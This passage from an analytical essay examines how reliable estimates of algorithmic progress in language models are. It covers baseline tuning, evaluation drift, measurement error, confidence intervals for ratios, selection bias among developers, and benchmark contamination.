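| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 | 75.6 |
| Automated search | 64.0 | 59.7 | 69.8 |

In the earlier scores, both newer designs beat the LSTM. After tuning, the LSTM was the best of the three on both test sets. Its lead did not extend to enwik8, where it was practically level with the highway network. Melis and colleagues could not rule out that their set-up favoured LSTMs, but thought it more likely that the highway network's inventors had already tuned it well, leaving less room for improvement. In parallel work, Stephen Merity and colleagues got a perplexity of 57.3 on Penn Treebank from another carefully regularised LSTM of the same size.

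The WikiText-2 results also show the effect of tuning alone more cleanly. A one-layer LSTM's perplexity fell from 76.3 with the best settings for Penn Treebank to 65.9 with settings tuned for WikiText-2. This 14% reduction, with the same design and parameter budget, equals more than a year of progress at the 10% a year that Ho and colleagues estimate. According to Melis and colleagues, earlier researchers had generally used settings tuned for Penn Treebank to produce their WikiText-2 scores.

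Luck made much less difference than the choice of settings. When Melis and colleagues retrained their best models from different random starting points, perplexity varied by about 0.4 on Penn Treebank and 0.5 on WikiText-2. They concluded that a gap of 1.0 is reliable. The best runs from tuning were only about one standard deviation better than the average retrained model on the validation text. Researchers who publish their luckiest run would therefore gain less than 1% on these test sets.

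Good tuning takes a lot of computation. The program needed about 1,500 trials for one LSTM. A grid search with five values for each of six settings would take $5^6$, or 15,625, trials. (The paper gives nearly 8,000, apparently because it calculates $6^5$.) The training compute in the eight-month estimate covers only the final run, so it omits nearly all the computation behind a score like this. Developers can't run 1,500 full trials of a very large model, so the omission probably most understates the computation behind small, older models, which would hide some progress.

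Better tuning over time has the opposite effect. Melis and colleagues list a 24-million-parameter LSTM from 2014 with a perplexity of 78.4 on Penn Treebank, compared with 58.3 for their own LSTM in 2017. The two models have the same size and training set, so a scaling law that includes a date would attribute the whole difference to the three years between them. The difference in loss is 0.30, or about 10% a year in perplexity, which matches the overall rate Ho and colleagues found.

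Part of the 20-point gap in perplexity came from real innovation. Removing a newer form of dropout from the 2017 model raised its perplexity by 6.2 points, and removing weight sharing between its input and output layers raised it by 4.9. If the two effects are additive, they explain just over half of the gap, and the rest comes from tuning, extra layers and smaller changes. Better tuning saves compute, so it is reasonable to count it as progress. But researchers can catch up on neglected tuning only once for each method, which makes these gains a poor guide to future ones.

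### Later tests of published improvements

Weak baselines distort claims about individual innovations more than they distort the long-run trend, because the trend uses each model's own score rather than its improvement over a baseline. Still, later studies suggest that unequal comparisons remained common after the LSTM era.

*Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021) retested many published changes to the transformer in one shared setting and found that many brought no improvement. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, did the same for 19 newer changes (20 counting the unmodified baseline). They trained each version with 1.2 billion parameters on the same 23 billion tokens and compared average scores on 12 tasks. After a correction for the number of tests, two changes were significantly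 better than the baseline and five were significantly worse. One of the two better changes then failed to train stably at 3 billion parameters.

Even the count of two successes may be too high. The main test treats the random variation between runs as known, although Zhao and colleagues estimated it from only three baseline runs. They also compared three runs of the best change directly with the three baseline runs and got a p-value of 0.0053, which is above the 0.0026 threshold that the same correction would set for 19 tests. But they did not tune each modification separately, so some might do better with their own settings.

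The effect of poor tuning can be measured directly in compute for optimisers, the procedures that update a model's weights during training. Many papers claim that a new optimiser reaches the same loss 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the usual choice. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tuned AdamW and ten alternatives with equal care. No alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and the best speedup fell to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters.

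Wen and colleagues also found that several earlier studies had used the same badly tuned AdamW baseline. Changing only its learning rate, which controls the size of each update, made training of a 100-million-parameter model up to twice as fast. With an eight-month halving time, a twofold speed-up equals eight months of progress, and a 1.1-fold speed-up equals about one month.

Settings other than the learning rate can also make a comparison unfair. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimisers, lists nine groups of settings that researchers should tune in an AdamW baseline, and recommends a comparable tuning budget for every method. It also warns that a comparison can be unfair to a new optimiser, which may do badly with settings chosen for AdamW.

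## How errors in scores become errors in the halving time

Loss falls very slowly as training compute rises, so a small error in a score corresponds to a large error in compute. To see how large, suppose that loss has no floor and that developers divide their compute well between parameters and data. Loss is then a simple power of compute, $L = kC^{-a}$, and the factor by which compute must rise to lower the loss from $L_1$ to $L_2$ is

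$$\frac{C_2}{C_1} = \left(\frac{L_1}{L_2}\right)^{1/a}$$

If a lenient evaluation lowers a model's perplexity by 10%, a true loss of 3.0 (a perplexity of about 20) is reported as 2.895, which is only 3.5% lower. But with an exponent $a$ of 0.05, the formula raises the ratio of the two losses to the 20th power, which gives 2.04, so the model appears to have had about twice as much compute as it did.

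The table repeats this calculation for other errors and for a lower exponent. The figures are illustrative arithmetic from the formula, not published estimates.

| Reduction in perplexity | Reduction in loss | Equivalent compute if $a$ = 0.05 | Equivalent compute if $a$ = 0.022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.010 | 1.07-fold | 1.16-fold |
| 10% | 0.105 | 2.0-fold | 5.1-fold |
| 20% | 0.223 | 4.7-fold | 33-fold |
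| 30% | 0.357 | 13-fold | 310-fold |

How much extra compute a 10% reduction in perplexity represents also depends on the starting loss. With a scaling exponent of 0.05, the reduction is equivalent to using 1.6 times as much compute at a loss of 4.4 and about three times as much at a loss of 2.0.

The lower exponent comes from the eight-month estimate itself. When a scaling law has separate terms for parameters and data, and developers divide compute optimally between them, the loss falls as compute grows with an exponent of $\alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$. The published values of 0.083 and 0.030 give 0.022, and the preprint's values of 0.068 and 0.040 give 0.025. Ho and colleagues write that their fit implies an exponent of roughly 1/20, close to the 0.048 that Jared Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020. This looks like a slip. The two fitted exponents average about 1/20, but compute is the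 product of parameters and data, so developers have to split any increase between them, and the loss falls only about half as fast.

Exponents near 0.05 are common elsewhere. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) gives 0.044 for a fit with no floor and 0.065 for one with a floor of about 0.99. Despite their different exponents, the two fits imply almost the same conversion. At a loss of 3.0, a 10% cut in perplexity is equivalent to a 2.25-fold increase in compute under the first and a 2.29-fold increase under the second. The paper also fits a curve with two exponents, 0.115 for small models and 0.032 for large ones, and suggests that the usual 0.05 may be an average of the two.

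The choice of exponent can change the halving time as much as the scores can. If perplexity falls by 10% a year at a loss of 3.0, the halving time is 11.6 months with an exponent of 0.05 and 5.1 months with 0.022. (In a full fit, a different exponent would also change how much of the fall is left over for the date to explain.)

### Random noise in the scores

Errors affect the estimate in different ways depending on where they occur. It helps to write the simplified scaling law with a date in it:

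$$\ln L = \text{constant} - a \ln C - sY$$

Here $s$ is the yearly proportional fall in loss at fixed compute. Efficiency grows at the rate $g = s/a$ per year, so the halving time is $\ln 2/g$, or $(a/s)\ln 2$.

Random noise in the scores leaves both $a$ and $s$ right on average but makes them less certain. Very little of this noise comes from random differences between training runs. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a standard deviation of 0.008 in loss across five copies of a 300-million-parameter model trained with different starting points and data orders. At a loss of 3.0, that is equivalent to changing compute by about 6% if the exponent is 0.05, or 13% if it is 0.022. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026) reports that, for two larger models trained on a trillion tokens, three repeated runs differed in loss by no more than about 0.06%.

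The preferred formula of Ho and colleagues has a far larger typical error, 0.22 in loss. A model with a predicted loss of 3.0 that scores 0.22 lower looks as if it had 4.6 times its actual compute with the higher exponent, or 32 times with the lower one. Most of that error must come from differences in methods, tuning and evaluation.

A long record averages much of it away. For $n$ independent results spread evenly over $T$ years, each with a typical error of $\sigma$, the standard error of a simple yearly slope is

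$$\text{SE} = \frac{\sigma\sqrt{12}}{T\sqrt{n}}$$

With $\sigma = 0.22$, 100 results and ten years, the standard error of the yearly fall in loss is 0.0076. A fall of 0.105 a year, which corresponds to 10% in perplexity, would have a 90% interval of about 0.093 to 0.118. If the exponent were known exactly, an estimated halving time of eight months would then have an interval of about 7 to 9 months. The preferred formula's interval is wider, at 3.3 to 11.3 months. Noise in the scores would not be enough to explain that width if the exponent were known and the effect of date were easy to separate from that of scale. But the formula has to estimate the exponents from the same data, and newer models also tend to be larger, which makes the two effects harder to separate.

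### Drift

Drift directly biases $s$. If a tenth of the yearly fall in loss comes from increasingly lenient evaluation, a tenth of the estimated growth in efficiency is spurious. This is true for any exponent $a$, because the same $a$ converts both the real and the spurious parts of the fall into compute.

An estimated halving time of 8 months should then be 8.9 months. This small error compounds, so over nine years the estimated gain is about 11,600-fold when it should be about 4,500-fold.

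### Errors in recorded size and training data

Random errors in the inputs are more troublesome than random errors in the scores, because they don't average out. If some parameter counts or data sizes are too high and others too low, models that look different in size may really be similar. Their losses will be similar too, so the fit will underestimate how much scale matters.

In a simple regression with one input, the fitted slope is the true slope multiplied by a factor that *Reflection on modern methods*, a medical statistics article, gives as

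$$\lambda = \frac{\sigma_x^2}{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

where $\sigma_x^2$ is the variance of the true input and $\sigma_e^2$ is the variance of the error. With the date also in the regression, $\sigma_x^2$ becomes the variance of log compute among models of the same date.

A lower exponent raises $s/a$ even if $s$ is right. But $s$ will usually be wrong as well. If compute has grown over the years and the fit gives it too little credit, the date receives some of the credit instead. Let $b$ be the yearly growth of log compute. The estimated growth in efficiency is then

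$$g_{\text{est}} = \frac{g}{\lambda} + b\,\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$$

Suppose the true halving time is 12 months and compute grows fourfold a year, the pace that Ho and colleagues cite. The estimated halving time is then 9.0 months if $\lambda = 0.9$ and 6.9 months if $\lambda = 0.8$. If models of the same date typically differ tenfold in compute, recorded compute must typically be off by about a factor of three for $\lambda$ to be 0.8.

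Few parameter counts are likely to be that far off. The figures for training data are more doubtful, because the preferred definition counts the size of the training set but not repeated passes over it.

Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate the general problem with ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which both rise on hot days. When they controlled for recorded temperature in simulated data for 120 days, the link vanished. When they controlled for people's rough ratings of how hot it felt, a correlation of 0.33 remained, and a spurious link appeared in 92% of 10,000 repeats. Publication date corresponds to ice cream sales, and recorded compute corresponds to the heat ratings. A larger dataset makes the problem worse because the false effect becomes more statistically significant.

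The bias tends to run in one direction, but it can run in the other. Brakenhoff, van Smeden and colleagues (2018), in *Random measurement error*, added artificial errors to the records of 7,395 patients with vascular disease to see how the estimated link between blood pressure and later heart attacks, strokes and deaths would change. Errors in one control variable weakened the estimated link and errors in another strengthened it, depending on how the variable was related to blood pressure and to the outcome. In the language model data, compute rises with the date and lowers the loss, so errors in compute would tend to exaggerate the effect of the date. Errors in the dates themselves would tend to understate it.

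Some recording errors are not random. *Misstatements, misperceptions, and mistakes in controlling for covariates in observational research* notes that errors can be correlated with the true values or with other variables, which makes the bias harder to predict. Assuming a single pass when a paper doesn't give the number of passes causes this kind of error, because the assumption is least accurate for small recurrent networks.

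Some evidence suggests that the fitted exponents are too low. Whitfill points out that controlled experiments give a data exponent of about 0.37, compared with about 0.04 in the fit of Ho and colleagues. If the yearly term were right and only the exponent were wrong, the estimate would overstate progress about ninefold. Whitfill attributes the low exponent more to developers' choices of scale than to recording errors, and calls the ninefold figure a first pass.

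Ninefold is probably far too much, because the two exponents measure different things. The experimental exponent applies only to the part of the loss above the floor, while Ho and colleagues set the floor to zero. Suppose the floor is 1.7 and the exponents for parameters and data are both 0.3, roughly the experimental values that Ho and colleagues quote. At a loss of 3.0, the total loss then falls with compute as if there were no floor and the exponent were 0.065, about three times 0.022.

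Ho and colleagues explain the gap differently. Most of their models fall in a range of compute where the competing scaling laws have similar slopes, so the data can hardly distinguish the laws. They also doubt that leaving out the floor matters, because their exponents barely changed when they included one. But the fitted floor for WikiText-103 was 0.000, with a 90% interval of −0.007 to 0.070. Because that floor was essentially zero, the comparison provides little evidence about how a realistic floor would change the exponents.

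### Why the interval is lopsided and can be negative

The halving time has the yearly fall in loss in its denominator, so when that fall might be close to zero, small errors in it can cause large errors in the halving time.

Suppose an analyst estimates that efficiency grows at a rate of 1.0 a year on a natural logarithmic scale, with a standard error of 0.4. The 90% interval for the growth rate is symmetric, from 0.34 to 1.66. The central estimate gives a halving time of 8.3 months, and the ends of the interval give 24 months and 5 months. The interval for the halving time is therefore asymmetric, extending 16 months above the central estimate and about 3 months below it.

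With a standard error of 0.7, the growth rate could be anything from −0.15 to 2.15. The plausible halving times are now all those above 3.9 months or below −55 months. A halving time of −55 months means that methods are getting worse and the compute needed doubles every 55 months. The two ranges meet at a growth rate of zero, where there is no progress and the halving time is infinite.

von Luxburg and Franz (2007), in *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios*, describe the three possible shapes. If the denominator is clearly different from zero, the result is an ordinary interval, usually a lopsided one. If the denominator could be zero but the numerator could not, the result has two pieces that each extend to infinity. If both could be zero, no value can be ruled out. They show geometrically that this is the same answer as Fieller's method, the standard solution for normally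 distributed data.

The usual bootstrap can't give the two-piece answer because it sorts the resampled ratios and cuts off both ends, which always leaves a bounded interval. Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, warns that any method that always gives bounded intervals can miss its intended confidence level by an arbitrary amount when the denominator may be near zero. Hwang's bootstrap avoids the problem by resampling a test statistic instead of the ratio.

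For example, when Ho and colleagues removed the transformers, leaving only older architectures, their 90% interval for the halving time was −11.7 to 8.0 months. Taken literally, that range includes a halving time of one day but excludes one of ten years. The preprint's estimate for the same subset has the same defect, with a central value of 8.8 months and a 95% interval of −30.6 to 34.8 months. The defect arises because sorting the halving times puts very slow progress at one end of the list and very slow decline at the other, although they are almost the same result.

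An interval for the yearly growth rate would be easier to interpret, because no progress means a growth rate of zero. The preferred formula's halving-time interval of 3.3 to 11.3 months corresponds to efficiency gains of between 2.1-fold and 12-fold a year. The growth rate is still a ratio with the scaling exponent in its denominator, but that exponent is fairly clearly above zero.

The 90% interval for the data exponent is 0.020 to 0.050. If the yearly data term stays at its central value of 0.038 and progress in the use of parameters is zero, that range alone gives halving times of 4.4 to 10.9 months, which is nearly as wide as the published interval. The match is partly a coincidence because the estimates are not independent, but uncertainty about how loss responds to data clearly accounts for much of the uncertainty about progress.

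### Could changes in evaluation explain the trend?

Ho and colleagues argue that inconsistent evaluations don't seriously undermine their results. Their estimates imply that a year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by about 10%, and they think year-to-year changes in typical evaluation procedures could not plausibly have that large an effect.

The argument has two weaknesses. The 10% comes from the same fit that drift would distort, so it is not an independent measure of real progress. And a single large shift toward more lenient evaluation can raise the slope of the whole record, even if evaluation doesn't become 10% more lenient every year.

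Suppose a change in practice lowers every perplexity by 30% from the midpoint of 11 evenly spaced years onwards, which is roughly what unconverted sub-word scores could do. The drop in loss is 0.357. If the years are numbered from −5 to 5, the slope of a straight line fitted to this step is

$$0.357 \times \frac{1+2+3+4+5}{2(1+4+9+16+25)} = 0.357 \times \frac{15}{110} \approx 0.049$$

The step therefore adds about 0.049 a year to the apparent fall in loss. A steady 10% yearly fall in perplexity lowers loss by 0.105 a year, so nearly half of an apparent trend of that size would be spurious.

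The table shows this case along with milder and harsher ones. The last column gives the halving time after the step is removed from a measured trend of 0.105 a year, which has an apparent halving time of eight months.

| One-off fall in perplexity | Papers affected after the midpoint | Length of record | Added yearly fall in loss | Corrected halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | all | 11 years | 0.014 | 9.3 months |
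| 30% | a quarter | 11 years | 0.012 | 9.0 months |
| 30% | all | 11 years | 0.049 | 15 months |
| 30% | all | 7 years | 0.076 | 29 months |

The seven-year case is relevant because most of the data come from 2017 to 2023. The same step has a larger effect on a shorter record.

These calculations make strong assumptions. The two harshest cases require every paper to switch at once without converting its scores, and the midpoint is the worst time to switch. The straight line also leaves out compute. In the real fit, model size and training data would probably account for some of the step, because later models are larger.

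Ho and colleagues also give good reasons to doubt the harshest cases. Within each test set, most models in their data have vocabularies of similar size, which suggests that most papers used the standard word list rather than sub-words. GPT-2 and Megatron-LM did use sub-words, but their papers report converted scores. The truth therefore seems closer to a quarter of later papers being affected, which adds only about a month to the halving time, than to all of them being affected.

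Other changes could add to this. If every paper also adopted de-tokenisation and a more favourable stride at the midpoint, each worth 10%, the three changes together would account for about three-quarters of the trend over 11 years. But the direction of the change in stride is unclear, and some other changes in evaluation have made progress look smaller. Producing the whole trend would take about seven separate 10% changes, all in the same direction and near the midpoint.

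Changes in evaluation are therefore unlikely to have created the trend, but that doesn't mean the halving time is accurate. With a moderate amount of drift, the true halving time could be ten or twelve months.

### Why a speed-up in a given year is hard to detect

The scores can support an average over a decade but not a claim about one year, because a shorter period has fewer results, and they are closer together in time. Both increase the standard error of the slope. If results arrive at a steady rate, the formula gives a standard error about 2.8 times as large when the period is halved.

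| Period | Independent results | Standard error of the yearly fall in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 100 | 0.008 |
| 5 years | 50 | 0.022 |
| 1 year | 10 | 0.24 |

For a single year, the standard error is more than twice the expected fall of 0.105, so even rapid progress could easily look like a decline in performance.

Comparing two five-year halves is more reasonable, but the difference between their slopes has a standard error of about 0.03. The difference would have to be about 0.085 a year to have an 80% chance of being detected at the usual 5% level. The yearly fall in loss would therefore have to more than double, from about 0.063 to 0.148. This calculation is optimistic because it treats the effect of compute as known and spreads the results evenly over time.

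The cutoff test Ho and colleagues ran, which compared progress before and after a chosen year, was therefore unlikely to detect any but a very large change.

The same weakness limits what they can say about a slowdown. They find that algorithms account for a smaller share of improvement between later models. Innovation may have slowed after the transformer, but they find faster growth in compute a more convincing explanation, partly because the estimated pace of algorithmic progress rose slightly after the 2018 cutoff. But a test that could easily miss a large speed-up could also miss a large slowdown, so this slight rise is only weak evidence against one.

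Drift also causes larger errors over short periods. A single 10% change in evaluation halfway through a five-year period adds about 0.032 a year to the fall in loss, which would look like a 30% increase in the pace of progress. A 30% change would add 0.107 a year and make the pace appear to double.

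## Telling better algorithms apart from more compute

Later models had both better methods and more compute, so the effects of the two would be hard to separate even with perfectly clean scores. Ho and colleagues list this among the limitations of their work.

Nobody observes algorithmic progress directly, so analysts estimate how much the growth in compute should have lowered the loss and credit the rest of the fall to better methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to the Solow residual, the part of economic growth that economists can't attribute to more labour or capital and credit to technology. Any error in the estimated effect of compute therefore becomes an error in the estimate of algorithmic progress.

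### Four invented models

Suppose there are only four models, and every recorded figure is exactly right.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $10^{20}$ | 4.00 |
| 2020 | $10^{21}$ | 3.60 |
| 2022, large | $10^{22}$ | 3.24 |
| 2022, small | $10^{20}$ | 3.60 |

Without the small 2022 model, the data can't separate the effect of more compute from the effect of better methods. Every two years, compute rises tenfold and the loss falls by 10%. That fall could come entirely from compute, with a scaling exponent of 0.046, entirely from better methods, or from any mixture of the two. Adding more models on the same trend would not narrow down these possibilities.

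Comparing the small 2022 model with the 2020 model separates the effect of better algorithms from that of more compute. Both reach a loss of 3.60, but the 2022 model uses a tenth of the compute. The compute needed for that loss therefore fell tenfold in two years, which is a halving time of 7.2 months.

But the whole estimate now depends on one model. The halving time would be 16 months if that model's loss were 3.75, and 3 months if it were 3.45. Either loss could occur without measurement error, if the developer had worse or better methods than others did in 2022.

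The effects of better algorithms and more compute are hard to separate when newer models also use more compute. If the correlation between date and log compute is $r$, the standard error of each estimated effect is $1/\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times what it would be with no correlation. A correlation of 0.9 makes it 2.3 times as large, and offsetting that would take about five times as many results. The correlation is likely to be substantial, since the compute budgets of notable models have grown about 4.1-fold a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites that figure and suggests that growing compute may explain most of the progress that other studies attribute to time.

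Without transformers, Ho and colleagues got a 90% interval of −11.7 to 8.0 months for the halving time of the compute needed, which shows how badly an attempt to separate better algorithms from more compute can fail. Removing 103 of 230 models should widen the uncertainty by only about a third, other things being equal, and the preferred formula's interval would still have excluded zero progress if widened that much. About nine in ten resamples also implied rapid change, with the compute needed either halving in less than 8 months or doubling within a year. One would expect this if many of the fits found that scale had almost no effect on loss, because an exponent near zero turns a small yearly change in loss into an enormous change in compute.

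### Developers choose their own compute

A regression can separate the effects of compute and date only because developers in the same year use different amounts of compute, as with the two invented models from 2022. In his August 2025 note, Whitfill argues that developers choose how much compute to use based on how good their methods are, which they learn, for instance, from small experiments.

The formula behind the eight-month estimate gives every developer the same efficiency on a given date. As Whitfill points out, this would rule out Anthropic having better algorithms than xAI, or xAI having better ones than academic groups. He adds a term $\varepsilon$ for how far a developer's efficiency in using data is above or below the trend for that date, on a logarithmic scale. To simplify the algebra, he also assumes unlimited parameters and no floor on the loss:

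$$\ln L = \ln B - \beta \ln D - \beta_{\text{year}}(Y - Y_0) - \beta\varepsilon$$

The published record doesn't contain $\varepsilon$, so the regression leaves it out. This doesn't bias the fit if $\varepsilon$ is unrelated to the amount of data $D$. If the two are related, the estimated effect of data includes some of the effect of the developer's skill, or lack of it.

Whitfill proves that the bias in the estimated rate of progress, $\beta_{\text{year}}/\beta$, has the opposite sign to the covariance between $\ln D$ and $\varepsilon$. The theorem assumes that training sets have grown over time, that more data helps, that methods have improved, and that any negative covariance is not too large.

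His proof also gives the size of the bias. Let $g$ be the true rate of progress, $b$ the yearly growth of $\ln D$, and $q$ the covariance divided by the variance of $\ln D$ around its trend over time. The estimates are then

$$\beta_{\text{est}} = \beta(1+q), \qquad g_{\text{est}} = \frac{g - bq}{1+q}$$

Among models of the same date, a developer with ten times as much data is on average $10^q$ times as efficient at using it. The second formula has the same form as the earlier one for errors in recorded compute, with $1+q$ in place of $\lambda$. But $q$ can be positive, so selection can bias the estimate in either direction.

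A positive $q$ is plausible because companies with strong data engineering may have both the largest training sets and the best algorithms. Large models then do well partly because of their developers' skill. The regression attributes the effect of that skill to scale, so the estimated exponent is too high and progress looks slower than it is.

The opposite error is also plausible. Whitfill imagines Anthropic with methods so good that it can beat xAI using only a modest amount of data. If Anthropic cares only about having the leading model, it has no reason to use more. Small training runs then do surprisingly well, so scale seems to matter little and algorithmic progress looks faster than it is.

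### A simulation with the real dates and dataset sizes

To see how large the bias could be, Whitfill generated artificial losses for the actual dates and training set sizes in Ho and colleagues' data. He set the data exponent to 0.37 and true progress to 45% a year, about half the rate Ho and colleagues had found. He then varied the correlation between $\ln D$ and $\varepsilon$, ran 1,000 simulations for each value, and fitted the regression without $\varepsilon$.

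| Correlation | Estimated yearly progress | Implied halving time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16.5% | 50 months |
| 0 | 45% (the true rate) | 18 months |
| −0.5 | 93% | 9 months |

(The percentages are continuous growth rates, so 45% means a 1.57-fold gain each year.)

The last row gives reason to doubt the eight-month estimate, because it shows that a true halving time of 18 months can look like nine. Whitfill warns against relying on the exact numbers, since they depend on his assumption about how much developers differ. He set the standard deviation of $\varepsilon$ to half the average gain in efficiency since the reference year.

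The selection in that row is not extreme. His formula and results imply that training sets in the data grew about 2.6-fold a year, and that $q$ is about −0.26 when the correlation is −0.5. A developer with ten times as much data would then use it a little over half as efficiently.

The same calculation works for the published fit, whose central values imply a halving time of 6.6 months. The true halving time is about 14 months if developers with ten times as much data are typically half as efficient, and about 4.3 months if they are typically twice as efficient.

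### The ninefold claim

The ninefold overstatement that Whitfill tentatively suggests would be a much larger bias. It is the ratio of the experimental data exponent, about 0.37, to the fitted one, about 0.04. The experiments keep the algorithms fixed, so selection can't affect them. (The published fit has an exponent of 0.030, which would make the ratio about twelve.)

This calculation assumes that selection distorts only the exponent, but according to his own proof it would distort the yearly term too. With an exponent of 0.37 and no floor, 2.6-fold growth in training data would cut the loss by about 30% a year even if methods did not change. In the published fit, larger training sets and better methods together shrink the data term by only about 6% a year. Correcting both the exponent and the yearly term would therefore lead to the absurd conclusion that methods got much worse every year.

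Selection therefore can't explain the whole gap between the exponents. The missing floor probably accounts for a large part of it.

Ho and colleagues attribute the low exponent to the range of compute in their data. If they are right, it would cause little error at moderate scales, because the scaling laws of Kaplan and Hoffmann differ greatly only below about $10^{18}$ to $10^{19}$ FLOP and above $10^{22}$ FLOP. Outside those limits, it could cause large errors. But this explanation is incomplete, because the fitted loss falls with compute only about half as fast as even Kaplan's law predicts.

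Whitfill mentions this explanation in a footnote and says the exponents could differ for many reasons besides selection. The ninefold figure is best treated as weak evidence that progress looks faster than it is. The theorem is much stronger evidence, and a twofold error would require only moderate selection.

### How much developers differ

Later work supports the premise that developers differ greatly in how efficiently they use compute. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analyses 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It relates each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, to its training compute, release period and developer. DeepSeek got an estimated 2.3 times as much out of its compute as a baseline group of small developers, and Microsoft an estimated 60 times as much. Even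 after accounting for developer and period, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were an estimated 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th.

They found only weak evidence for the direction of the bias. Developers of larger models seemed to be less efficient, which would make progress look faster than it was, but the relationship was not statistically significant. They suggest one reason could be that repeated experiments are easier at small scale.

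Giving each developer its own constant keeps any lasting advantage the developer has out of the estimated effect of compute. But the coefficients that Mertens and colleagues report for different groups of models show that this does not reliably separate better algorithms from more compute. The last column of the table converts these coefficients into the gain in compute efficiency between the first period, which ended in September 2023, and the last, which began in July 2024.

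| Models included | Number | Rise in log-odds of the score from tenfold compute | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 809 | 0.79 | 7.5-fold |
| Major developers | 122 | 0.89 | 2.2-fold |
| Major developers, less compute | 61 | 1.10 | 1.7-fold |
| Major developers, more compute | 61 | 0.47 | 51-fold |

The 2.2-fold and 1.7-fold gains are not statistically distinguishable from no progress. The 51-fold gain is large partly because scores in that group rise slowly with compute, so the same improvement in score corresponds to a much larger increase in compute. Better methods may have helped large models more, but with 61 models in each half, the difference could also be largely noise.

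### Ho's response

Anson Ho has accepted much of the criticism. In his 2026 essay for Epoch AI, he calls his earlier assumption that all developers have equally good methods at any given time "clearly false", and describes Whitfill's argument as "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". He adds that Whitfill found a bug in the code for the eight-month estimate, but fixing it changed the numbers only slightly.

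Ho still believes that efficiency improves several-fold a year, partly because different estimation methods all point to rapid progress. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the methods all use existing models, whose developers chose how much compute to use. If those choices bias one estimate, they may bias the others in the same direction.

Ho's comparison of two OpenAI models is more persuasive. GPT-3, from 2020, and gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, used about the same training compute, but the newer model scores substantially better on MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro. Ho estimates that the compute needed to reach a given score fell two- to fivefold a year, halving about every 5 to 12 months. Because OpenAI developed both models, differences between developers can't explain the improvement. The estimate still depends on how scores rise with compute, which Ho estimates from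 other GPT models.

### What would separate the two causes

The most direct solution is for researchers to assign the compute themselves, training an old method and a new one with the same series of budgets. The budget then no longer depends on how good the method is. Whitfill recommends such experiments, but they are expensive, and results from small runs may not hold for large ones if a method's benefit depends on scale.

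His other suggestion is to find an outside cause of differences in compute, which economists call an instrument. It must change how much compute or data developers use without affecting the loss in any other way. If $Z$ is the instrument, then among models of the same date the simplified equation gives

$$\beta = -\frac{\text{Cov}(Z, \ln L)}{\text{Cov}(Z, \ln D)}$$

A delayed delivery of chips reduces a developer's compute for reasons unrelated to its algorithms. But a developer that is short of chips may work harder on efficiency, and any change in its progress could then not be attributed to compute alone.

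*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) studies how AI companies trade off researchers against compute, using local wages for skilled workers as an instrument for the cost of researchers relative to compute. Wages would be a poor instrument for algorithmic progress, since places with high wages may also attract better researchers.

The cheapest approach is to use families of models that a developer trained at several sizes with the same algorithms and data sources. In the simplified equation, two models from one family have the same date and the same $\varepsilon$, so both cancel out:

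$$\ln L_1 - \ln L_2 = -\beta(\ln D_1 - \ln D_2)$$

An analyst can estimate $\beta$ from such pairs, subtract the effect of data from every model's loss, and fit the remainder as a function of the date. Selection then no longer biases the trend, because $\varepsilon$ is by definition uncorrelated with the date.

Ho and colleagues took this approach with Meta's Llama families in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, but the slopes differed considerably between families. An exponent estimated from one training recipe may not apply to another, especially to the recurrent networks that make up much of the older data.

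## Replaced benchmarks and the attempt to join them into one series

Comparing models from different developers requires a score for every model, and few recent models have a published perplexity on Penn Treebank or WikiText. Companies that sell online access to a model often hide its token probabilities, which are needed to calculate perplexity. Perplexity is also less informative about a modern model than it was about a recurrent network. After the main training run, developers train chat and reasoning models on worked answers and on problems with checkable solutions. This post-training can make a model much better at mathematics without improving its predictions of Wikipedia articles, some of which it has probably seen already.

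Studies of progress since 2023 therefore rely mostly on task benchmarks, which are sets of questions or jobs that evaluators can mark. Scores on these benchmarks are closer to what users care about than perplexity is. But most of the benchmarks saturate within a year or two, so measuring a long trend requires joining results from several of them. Differences in evaluation procedure can also change a task score even more than they change a perplexity.

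### Prompts, agent software and practice

On a multiple-choice test, an evaluator can show a language model only the question and compare the probabilities of the full text of each answer, or list the answers with letters and compare the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D". The lm-eval paper, *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, tried both methods on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions. Mistral-7B, a small open model from 2023, scored about 50% with answer texts and 72% with letters. Falcon-7B, an open model of similar size, scored 40% with answer texts and 26% with letters, which is close to guessing.

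Mistral-7B is the better model under both procedures, but its lead is 10 points under one and 46 under the other. The letter format tests both whether a model knows the science and whether it can match a letter to an answer. If later models are generally better at this matching, a switch from answer texts to letters will exaggerate progress.

Developers can also train a model on the kind of task in a test without using any of the test questions. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) studied this by comparing models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For the same training compute, models from after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher than older ones on MMLU and about 17 points higher on GSM8K. After every model received the same additional training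 on similar tasks, the newer models' advantage essentially disappeared.

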